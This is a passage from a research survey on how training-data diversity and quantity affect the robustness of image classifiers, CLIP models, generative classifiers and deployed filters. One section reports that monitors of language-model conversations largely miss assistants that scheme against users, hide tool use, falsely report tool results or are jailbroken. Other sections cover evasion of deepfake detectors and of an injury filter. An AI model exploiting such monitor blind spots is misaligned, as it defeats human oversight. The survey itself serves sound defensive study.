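Generated pictures made a much larger difference to robust accuracy than the additional signal did. But the rows also differ in network design and length of training, so the pictures can't account for the whole increase from 55.3% to 71.3%. The second and third rows use the same network, but the run with 20 million pictures was six times as long. Doubling the length of training with 1 million pictures raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, which suggests that the additional pictures account for much of the 4-point difference between those two rows.

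The additional signal improved both kinds of accuracy in every row, and it helped most when there were no generated pictures. On ImageNet, it also raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4% against changes of up to 4/255. Learning from noisy pictures was not enough by itself. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network that had learned to classify noisy pictures, robust accuracy with 1 million generated pictures fell to 62.6%, below the result without the additional signal.

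Generated pictures and diffusion representations seem to help in different ways. Huang and colleagues counted how many independent directions in a classifier's representation were needed to keep 99% of its standard accuracy. A classifier trained adversarially on real pictures needed 14. Adding generated pictures reduced this to 11, while adding only the diffusion representations raised it to 42. The diffusion representations thus led the classifier to use more varied features, while the generated pictures concentrated the useful information in fewer.

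Earlier research found that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones, which may be one reason they help. Huang and colleagues therefore question whether realism is the main reason. If ease of classification also matters, some of the benefit may resemble that of easy examples in small datasets. Testing this would require generated pictures that are equally realistic but differ in difficulty.

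### The best current scores

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR10, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The ranking relies mainly on AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, but it also records lower accuracies found with other attacks, which can change the order. A modified version of the leading network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a different attack, which put it in second place.

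On CIFAR100, which has as many training photographs as CIFAR10 but divides them among 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, achieved by a network trained on 50 million generated pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same two networks as the leaders, so the top scores have changed little since 2023 on CIFAR100 and 2024 on CIFAR10.

Older entries also suggest that more pictures are not always better. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists three networks of the same design, WideResNet-28-10. One from 2019 used additional unlabelled photographs and reached 59.5%. One from 2021 used 100 million generated pictures and reached 63.4%. The 2023 network in the table above used 20 million pictures from a newer generator and reached 67.3%. Training methods also improved between these entries, so the better pictures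 don't account for the whole gain.

The additional data protect mainly against the kind of change used in training. In a small test described in the same documentation, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR10 pictures under the heaviest artificial fog, compared with 31.1% for the 2019 network, which was trained adversarially with extra photographs. However, adversarial training does help on average across a wider collection of natural alterations.

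## Comparisons of models trained on different datasets

Most research groups cannot afford to train dozens of networks on hundreds of millions of images each. But they can download trained networks, test them all on the same altered or unfamiliar images, and relate the results to the networks' training data. Such comparisons cover far larger datasets than the controlled grids, which had at most 70,000 images.

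### Effective robustness

Models with higher standard accuracy usually also do better on unfamiliar pictures, so a raw comparison would mostly reward the models that were better to begin with. *Effective robustness* corrects for this. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, credit the measure to Taori and colleagues. It requires an ordinary test set $D_1$, usually that of ImageNet, and a shifted one $D_2$, such as sketches of the same objects. From the accuracies of many standard ImageNet models on both sets, the researcher fits a function $\beta$ that predicts the second accuracy from the first. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

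$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{D_2}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{D_1}(f)\big).$$

For example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by nearly the same procedure. A model with 75% standard accuracy should therefore reach about 63% on it. If it reaches 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Training on a random subset of the same dataset lowers accuracy on both standard and unfamiliar images but usually leaves effective robustness unchanged. The measure can therefore separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount. However, a model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate, because a classifier that guesses at random is no less accurate on unfamiliar images than on standard ones. Comparisons are most reliable between models with similar standard accuracy.

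### Thirty-six models and six families of alteration

The broadest comparison of training data and altered images is by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some had learned from class labels, some from images alone and some from images with captions. The alterations belong to six families:

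| Family | Change to the picture |
|---|---|
| Random colour changes | A random shift in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness |
| Circle masks | A pattern of circles over the picture, at four opacities |
| Polygon masks | Coloured, nested polygons over the picture, in seven versions |
| Cut-out objects | The object alone, on a black or randomly patterned background |
| Corruptions | Noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five strengths |
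| Renditions | Paintings, sketches, embroidery and the like, showing the same kinds of object |

For each alteration $A$, Zimmerli and colleagues computed the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified pictures that a classifier $C$ gets wrong after the change. With $S$ for the set of pictures that $C$ classified correctly at first,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf 1\big[C(A(x))\neq y\big].$$

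They averaged the rates within each family and then across the six families. Renditions have no unaltered originals, so they estimated the rate for renditions from the difference in accuracy between renditions and ordinary photographs. Where they could also compute the rate directly, such estimates were about 3 points too low on average.

Most of these alterations are fixed in advance or random rather than optimised against each model, so an ASR of 20% does not mean a robust accuracy of 80%.

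Overall, the ASR fell slowly as the number of training images $x$ increased:

$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}x.$$

At the two ends of the range, this gives

$$55.53-3.16\times6.08\approx36\%\quad\text{for 1.2 million images},$$
$$55.53-3.16\times10.34\approx23\%\quad\text{for 22 billion images}.$$

With 18,000 times as much training data, alterations succeed only about 13 percentage points less often, but they still succeed on more than a fifth of pictures.

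The source of the images also made a difference. The line for datasets collected automatically from the web and the line for other datasets both fall by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in the number of images. The line for web data is about 6.6 points higher, so a model trained on web data would need roughly 30 times as many images to match one trained on other data. The single line for all models is flatter because the largest datasets come mainly from the web. Most of the web-trained models also learned from captions, so the training method may account for part of the gap.

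### Separating data size from model size

Developers tend to train larger networks on larger datasets. In this sample, data size and model size have a correlation of 0.59, so the line for data also reflects some of the benefit of larger networks. To separate the two, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a formula with both the number of images $D$ and the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N.$$

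For a network of fixed size, ten times as much data lowers the ASR by only 0.46 points. Together, the two fits imply that ten times as much data typically comes with a network about 1.6 times as large, and that the larger network accounts for about 2.7 points of the 3.16-point drop.

This probably understates the effect of data. The 36 models differ in much more than size, and comparisons between networks of the same design suggest a larger effect:

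| Network | Training data | Images | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2, base size | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 25.4% |
| BEiTv2, base size | The same, plus a larger version of ImageNet | 14 million | 20.1% |
| CLIP, large size | MetaCLIP, smaller version | 400 million | 27.1% |
| CLIP, large size | MetaCLIP, full version | 2.5 billion | 24.3% |
| CLIP, large size | DFN, filtered for quality | 2 billion | 24.0% |

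The two MetaCLIP rows show a fall of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, and the two BEiTv2 rows show a fall of about 5 points. Two pairs of networks are little evidence, and the second BEiTv2 network also had an extra stage of training. But Zimmerli and colleagues note that CLIP networks of the same design were almost always more robust after training on more data.

The largest DINOv2 network had an ASR of 10.3%, the lowest of all 36 models. DINOv2 networks were trained without labels on 142 million selected images, and the line for data predicts an ASR of about 30% for that many images. The best SigLIP networks, which learn from captions, had almost as low an ASR after training on about 155 times as many images. One of them has almost the same number of parameters as the largest DINOv2 network, so model size doesn't explain why DINOv2 did as well with far less data. Careful selection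 of images is one plausible explanation, but the training methods also differ.

However, selection alone did not make the smaller DINOv2 networks robust. All four networks trained on the same images, but circle masks succeeded 60.2% of the time against the smallest and 13.4% of the time against the largest. Network design and training can also greatly affect robustness. Circle masks succeeded 80.4% of the time against a ResNet-50 and 18.0% of the time against a Swin-L, although Zimmerli and colleagues list both as trained on the same 1.2 million images.

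Filtering a dataset may also create new weaknesses. The CLIP network trained on the filtered DFN data was more robust to colour changes than the two MetaCLIP networks, but the most opaque circles fooled it more often (87.7%, against 83.0% and 77.3%). Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, but did not test this.

### Fine-tuning on geometric masks

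Zimmerli and colleagues also ran a small controlled experiment on mask variety. They trained three copies of a ResNet-50 for three more passes over ImageNet, with polygon masks on half of the pictures. The masks had a single pattern in one colour scheme for the first copy, the same pattern in two colour schemes for the second, and random patterns in two colour schemes for the third. The copies differed only in how varied their masks were.

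All three retrained copies resisted masks with new shapes. Masks made of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons succeeded against the original network 38.7% and 46.8% of the time, but less than 16% of the time against each copy. The copies also withstood rotated and more opaque masks. They were less robust to new colours, and the copy trained on only one colour scheme did worst. On masks that were new in every respect, the copy trained on random patterns beat the others by about 18 points. As with the pixel noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, training on one variation gave limited protection against another, but training on more varied masks helped.

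Six people classified masked pictures from ten classes to test whether the objects were still recognisable. At the highest opacity they were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the network retrained on one pattern and 26.2% for the original network. Each person saw only 25 pictures per opacity, so the small gap between people and the retrained network is uncertain.

### Why CLIP withstands changes of style

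As training data increased, ASR fell far more steeply for renditions than for the other five families. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections already contain drawings and paintings but rarely contain artificial blur or noise. Researchers have debated the same explanation for CLIP since 2022.

The original CLIP consists of two networks, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One computes a representation of a picture, and the other of a text. A contrastive loss makes the representations similar for a picture and its own caption and dissimilar for other pairs. To classify a picture, a program compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a fox" and chooses the closest. CLIP loses about half as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as earlier models do, and it does much better on sketches and other unusual pictures.

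Fang and colleagues considered five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, learning from captions, the phrases used for classification, and the contrastive loss. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained CLIP on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. Both models had about the same effective robustness, well below that of the original CLIP.

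In another experiment, Fang and colleagues started from a network trained on 15 million Flickr images without their captions. They then trained it to classify the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Changing the phrases or using contrastive losses on ImageNet brought little or no effective robustness, and earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation. They concluded that CLIP is robust because its training data are more diverse. But they compared data from different sources without varying diversity separately, so their experiments show that the source matters but not which of its properties is responsible.

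Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared six sources of captioned images, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and Reddit did best on household objects in unusual positions. Training on a mixture of 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a large web collection, gave an effective robustness between those from training on 15 million images from either source alone. Training on all 30 million images also gave an intermediate result. The mixtures were more diverse, but they gave less robustness than the better source alone. A mixture may still be a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect, because the best source differed between tests.

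### Quantity against diversity in pretraining

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, examined a more common situation, in which a developer takes a pretrained network and continues training it on her own data. Their final task was to identify 182 animal species in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The shifted test set came from cameras that were not in the training data. They varied one property of the pretraining data at a time:

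| Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness on new cameras |
|---|---|
| Fewer images | Clearly lower, but 25,000 images still helped |
| 5 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones | Lower, but still better than no pretraining |
| Only objects instead of only animals | About the same |
| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | The same |
| More subclasses within each class | The same |
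| Fractals instead of photographs | Lower, even with ten times as many images |

Ramanujan and colleagues found that quantity mattered most, and that diversity made little difference once the number of images was fixed. This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who ruled out quantity and credited diversity. But Ramanujan and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of pretraining remains after further training on a separate task, a step Fang and colleagues did not include. The two groups also use "diversity" differently. Most of Ramanujan and colleagues' pretraining sets contained only photographs, as did their final test, so their experiment doesn't show how adding drawings would affect a network's ability to recognise drawings.

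### Whether web data already contain the test

CLIP classifies sketches much better than ImageNet models do, and near-duplicates of the test sketches in its training data explain little of this advantage. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in a standard sketch test had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They combined a deduplicated half of LAION with ImageNet, then removed the 8.3 million of 201 million images that were closer to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet image was. A CLIP model trained on the rest was 44.8% accurate on the sketches, compared with 50.2% without the removal. An ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would be expected to reach only about 14%.

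However, this procedure removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled one in the test, and left many other sketches in the training data. In a follow-up that challenges the earlier conclusion, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions. It found at least 11 million renditions in the dataset from the previous study. They then trained CLIP on four sets of 57 million images and tested it on pictures that the classifier had also checked for style:

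| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random sample. The ratio was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. CLIP therefore does well on drawings largely because it trained on millions of them, which means they are not really out-of-distribution for it.

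This does not explain CLIP's robustness on shifted test sets of photographs, such as those showing objects from unusual angles. On these, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as one trained on the full mixture, so some other property of web photographs must be responsible. The table also qualifies the finding about dilution. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered the score on photographs by less than one point and raised the score on renditions by 23 points, so a mixture can be well worth using when it adds a style that would otherwise be missing.

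### Newer replies

If CLIP needs drawings in its training data to recognise drawings, a developer may want to know whether other styles can partly replace the one she lacks. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training CLIP models on datasets of similar size but with different styles. All of them had to classify sketches of object classes that most of the training sets did not show as sketches:

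| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes that were possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Many styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

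Other styles closed a little over two-fifths of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the right classes. The third row shows that additional data can hurt. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to label any sketch as one of the classes that appeared as sketches in its training data. When those classes were not available as answers, the additional sketches helped. Diversity also failed for very simple line drawings made in a few seconds. CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of these drawings for classes that appeared in this style in its training data, but only 1.7% for the others.

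Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same kinds of mixture. These became more robust as the styles became more diverse, but CLIP remained ahead. CLIP's lead is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions add nothing. Kempf and colleagues think richer captions may explain the difference. If so, variety in the text matters as well as variety in the images.

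*CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba, a different type of network, and trained the model on 12 million captioned images. It beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many images on one of five shifted test sets. But its average advantage over the best transformer trained for the comparison was only 2 points, so the single result may overstate the benefit of the new design. *MicroCLIP* (2026) trained a CLIP model for microscope images. Using all the available images instead of a quarter of them, without changing their composition, raised accuracy on new combinations from 60.4% to 67.0% but lowered it on new cell lines and new image sources. Balancing the composition of the training data raised accuracy on new cell lines from 25.4% to 31.5%.

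### Generative classifiers trained on the same data

All these comparisons look for the cause of robustness mainly in the data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, kept the data fixed and changed what the model learns to predict. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is for each label, $p(x\mid y)$, and then chooses

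$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is how common the label is.

For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model that takes the class as an additional input. To classify an image, they added random noise to it, had the model predict the noise once for each possible class, and chose the class with the smallest prediction error. For text, they trained a language model on comments with the label placed before the first word. To classify a new comment, they put each label before it in turn and chose the label that made the comment most probable.

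A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut gives the right answer on most training samples. A generative one still has to account for the rest of the input, so it also learns the features that define the class. Li and colleagues trained all models from scratch and chose their settings using only familiar data. In the table, the accuracy under shift is for new sources or for the group of inputs on which the model did worst:

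| Task | Discriminative: familiar data | Under shift | Generative: familiar data | Under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds, on misleading backgrounds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair or not, with few blond men | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images from later years | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
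| Toxic comments, across demographic groups | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under shift on all five tasks, so the training data alone do not determine how much a model relies on shortcuts. But the size of the advantage depends on which discriminative model they are compared with. On the hair task, a discriminative model trained on equal numbers of examples from each class reached 68.9%, almost as high as the generative model. Effective robustness clearly improved only on hair and toxic comments. On birds and satellite images, the generative models were more accurate both with and without the shift, but stayed on the same trend line as the discriminative models.

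The generative image models also had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest discriminative ones. Larger discriminative networks did no better on the bird task, but they were still much smaller than the generative model. The comment task gives a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues trained the same language model both ways. It reached 35.7% accuracy on the worst group when trained to predict the label from the text, and 61.4% when trained to predict the text from the label.

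Li and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to examine when generative classifiers should have an advantage over discriminative ones. One input indicates the class with slight noise, another is a shortcut that matches the class 90% of the time, and 1,024 further inputs are pure noise. A linear generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after 16 training samples, while a discriminative one relied on it until it had thousands of samples. But when the useful input was four times as noisy, the generative classifier did worse on both familiar and shifted data. The generative classifier favours the input that agrees most consistently with the label, which helps only if that input is not the shortcut.

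The method is also slow. A diffusion model has to process each picture several times for every possible class, which Li and colleagues consider impractical at present. The text version needs only one pass per class, so a spam filter would need two passes per message. Standard accuracy on toxic comments fell by almost 11 points, so the filter's developer would still have to decide whether better results on unusual messages justify more errors on ordinary ones.

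## Tests of working filters on kinds of input they were not trained on

A developer can't train a filter on kinds of input that don't exist yet. Researchers can imitate this by leaving known kinds of input out of the training data and then testing the filter on them. Several teams did so in 2026 for practical classifiers, such as ones that monitor conversations with a language model or recognise manipulated faces. Real data are less controlled than a grid of car models and viewpoints. A new source usually brings more samples, different recording habits and a different share of each label, and any of these may affect the result.

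### Guard models and unseen kinds of unsafe conversation

Existing guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar kinds of input because their training data may already contain the test cases. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then tested them on seven kinds of unsafe conversation excluded from that set. They used a language model to check samples of the training data for each kind. It found matches in less than 3% of conversations for six kinds and in 7.8% for the seventh (attempts to control the user), and Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes.

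A guard model scores each conversation and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The experimenters set the threshold so that the model flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that it flagged. The table gives recall for a 9-billion-parameter guard model. The last three columns show attempts to improve on the basic model.

| Kind of unsafe conversation | Guard model | With two anomaly detectors | "Union" | "All-but-one" |
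|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | – | – |
| Assistant tries to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Assistant plans secretly against the user | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Assistant hides its use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
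| Assistant gives false reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure program code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with the anomaly detectors, but these averages include the kinds of input the guard model was trained on. On the other kinds, the guard model caught less than a third of unsafe conversations.

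Recall was highest on unseen kinds of input that resembled the training data, which consisted mostly of harmful answers to ordinary questions. It was close to zero when the harm was in program code or tool use. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so the model may have learned to classify conversations with tool calls as harmless.

A larger model helped only a little. In another family of language models, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters raised the average for the seven unseen kinds from 21.5% to 28.5%. Using the highest score from five guard models did not help, because all five gave very similar scores.

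### Separating diversity from resemblance

More varied training data might let filters recognize kinds of input they were not trained on. When Feng and colleagues added conversations with hidden tool use to the training data, recall on false reports about tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Both kinds of input involve tools, so the improvement may come from their similarity and be only weak evidence that diversity helps in general.

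To separate the two effects, they compared two ways of using the same added data. Suppose the held-out kind is secret planning. For the "union", they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the six other kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if at least one of the six flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model on the original data plus all six other kinds. With $S^j$ for the model trained on added kind $j$, $S^{-i}$ for the model trained on every kind except $i$, and $t$ for the thresholds, the two recalls on kind $i$ are

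$$\Pr\big[\exists\, j\neq i:\ S^{j}(x)>t_j\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\big[S^{-i}(x)>t_{-i}\big].$$

If secret planning resembles one of the other kinds, both numbers improve. If the single model does clearly better, it has probably learned something from the combination that it could not have learned from any single addition.

The single model did much better on secret planning and hidden tool use, about the same on most other kinds, and worse on jailbreaks. Only the gain on secret planning appeared in all six language models tested. In the largest model of the second family, combining the data lowered recall on false reports about tools from 27.8% to 7.3%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diversity alone.

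The comparison is slightly uneven. Each of the six models in the union may flag a different 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the union may raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single model. This favours the union and may hide some of the benefit of diversity. But the single model trained on more added conversations than any of the six, so quantity may explain part of its advantage.

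### Anomaly detectors beside a filter

An anomaly detector measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data, not whether it is harmful. A developer can run one alongside a guard model and flag conversations that look unsafe or very unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues tested two main types of detector.

The first uses perplexity. A language model trained on safe conversations reads a new one and, at each step, assigns a probability to the next word or word fragment $w_t$. Over $T$ steps, the perplexity is

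$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every correct next word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Text unlike the training data has a higher perplexity.

The second uses the Mahalanobis distance. The program takes the guard model's internal representation $h$ of each safe training conversation and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these representations. The distance of a new conversation is

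$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

This distance accounts for how much each direction normally varies. Suppose two numbers in the representation are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among safe conversations. A deviation of 1 gives a distance of 1 for the first number and 10 for the second.

The experimenters added $\lambda$ times the anomaly score to the guard model's score. They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the unseen kinds did not influence the choice. With both detectors, average recall on the seven unseen kinds rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. In the smallest model of the second family, the detectors raised average recall to 29.9%, slightly more than a guard model 20 times as large achieved alone. For the largest model in the first family, however, adding both detectors raised the average by only 0.4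 points.

Perplexity helped with flattery, where many words are unusual, but not with deception about tools, where a few unusual words barely change the average over a long conversation. The Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative gains on kinds of input whose representations were far from those of the training conversations.

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, though. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with the perplexity detector, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector. With the Mahalanobis detector, it caught only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code, so the detector's measure of unusualness had little to do with danger in these two cases.

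Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the data that define "normal" reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. However, the developer has to notice the problem before fixing it, and the next unfamiliar language or topic may need its own fix.

### More text generators, same number of texts

A detector of AI-written text faces a similar problem whenever a company releases a new language model. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 12,000 texts split equally among two, three, four or five families of language models. They tested the detectors on OPT and FLAN-T5, two families missing from training. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

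| Detector | OPT, 2 training families | OPT, 5 families | FLAN-T5, 2 families | FLAN-T5, 5 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.8% | 78.1% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| IT:CLUST | 69.4% | 68.4% | 53.1% | 53.6% |
| PECOLA | 70.1% | 81.1% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| SCRN | 69.2% | 76.1% | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| New detector | 73.1% | 83.2% | 54.7% | 64.5% |

Four of the five detectors improved on both test families, although the number of texts per training family fell from 6,000 to 2,400. One likely reason is that a pattern found in only one family can identify up to half of the AI-written training texts when there are two families, but at most a fifth when there are five. Patterns common to all families therefore become relatively more useful, and they are also more likely to appear in text from a new model.

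The new detector encourages this directly. It computes one representation for deciding whether a person or a machine wrote the text and another for identifying the family, and training penalises the first if the family can be identified from it. When trained on two families, the detector was barely better than BERT on OPT texts, but when trained on five it was 5.1 points better. IT:CLUST's results hardly changed, so diverse data do not help every training method.

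Pu and colleagues conclude that diversity matters rather than volume. Their experiment supports the claim that diversity matters, but it can't rule out an effect of volume because they never varied the volume while holding the number of families fixed. In their main comparison, which used six families and a much larger pool of texts, the new detector reached 89.1% on OPT and 68.9% on FLAN-T5. The extra texts may have contributed to that gain along with the sixth family.

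Better accuracy on new generators also did not make the detector robust to altered text. Small word-level changes to the OPT texts lowered its accuracy from 89.1% to an average of 72.1%.

### More driving conditions

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, studied networks that steer a simulated car. These networks are not filters, but the simulator can vary the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users separately. One network trained on rural roads on dry summer days, a second also on the same roads at night, and a third also on city streets by day. All three used picture representations from a large pretrained model. The table shows their success rates, in summer unless it gives another season.

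| Test conditions | 1 training environment | 2 environments | 3 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry, day, cars (in all training sets) | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Urban, dry, day, cars | 60.6% | 70.1% | In training |
| Urban, rain, day, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, rain, day, animals | 84.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Rural, dry, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, winter, snow, day, cars | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

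Adding city streets to the training data helped most with city streets in the rain. Adding night driving raised success on dry city streets by day, but lowered it slightly in the rain and even at night when there were animals on the road. Each figure comes from 100 simulated drives, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the new environments from that of any additional recordings that came with them.

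The study's main result on quantity has a similar problem. Mallak and Maalouf report that success in unfamiliar conditions rose by 11.8 points when they increased the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14, but the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets were recorded in summer, success rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A network trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for one trained on five spring drives, so the choice of recordings mattered at least as much as their number.

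### Several kinds of attack in adversarial training

Diversity can also come from the altered inputs used in adversarial training. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five types of network to recognise faces that software had manipulated. In each adversarially trained version, adversarial examples made up 20% of the training pictures, whether they came from one attack method or three, and whether they were prepared against one type of network or several. The table shows the percentage of attacked pictures that the detectors misclassified, so lower is better. "Same type" means that the attacker prepared the pictures against the same type of network as the detector.

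| Adversarial examples in training | Familiar dataset, same type | Familiar dataset, other type | New dataset, same type | New dataset, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| One attack, one type of network | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| One attack, several types | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Three attacks, one type | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
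| Three attacks, several types | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On the familiar dataset, training on more varied attacks made the detectors much more robust. On a dataset with a different method of face manipulation, the paper's results show a slightly higher error rate after the most varied training than after no adversarial training, although its text describes a modest reduction.

Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. On familiar pictures, the unseen attack succeeded 30% to 40% of the time, well below its success rate against ordinary detectors. On the new dataset, each of the three attacks, when left out of training, succeeded more often than it had against ordinary detectors.

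Two features of the design limit what these results show. The attacker prepared all test pictures against ordinary detectors, so even the 1.1% figure does not measure robustness against an attacker who adapts to the adversarially trained detectors. The error rates also count pictures that a detector would have misclassified without an attack, and such mistakes are more common on the new dataset. On unaltered pictures from that dataset, the most varied adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.829. It therefore improved one kind of out-of-distribution performance without making the detectors more robust to attacks on the new dataset.

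### Redwood Research's injury filter

An earlier project used people instead of programs to find the difficult cases. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a filter that rejects a proposed next sentence of a story if it introduces an injury. Contractors wrote examples that the filter wrongly accepted, and the team retrained it on these examples, machine-made paraphrases of them and a further round of human rewrites. The team removed one ordinary sample for each one it added, so every version had 166,210 training samples.

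After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with special software, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary stories did not change. Each version missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a large random test, using a very strict threshold that also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

Doubling the time is a modest gain against a determined attacker, who may need only one success. A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said the result fell well short of the original aim of a filter with no detectable failures. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and a team member found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes.

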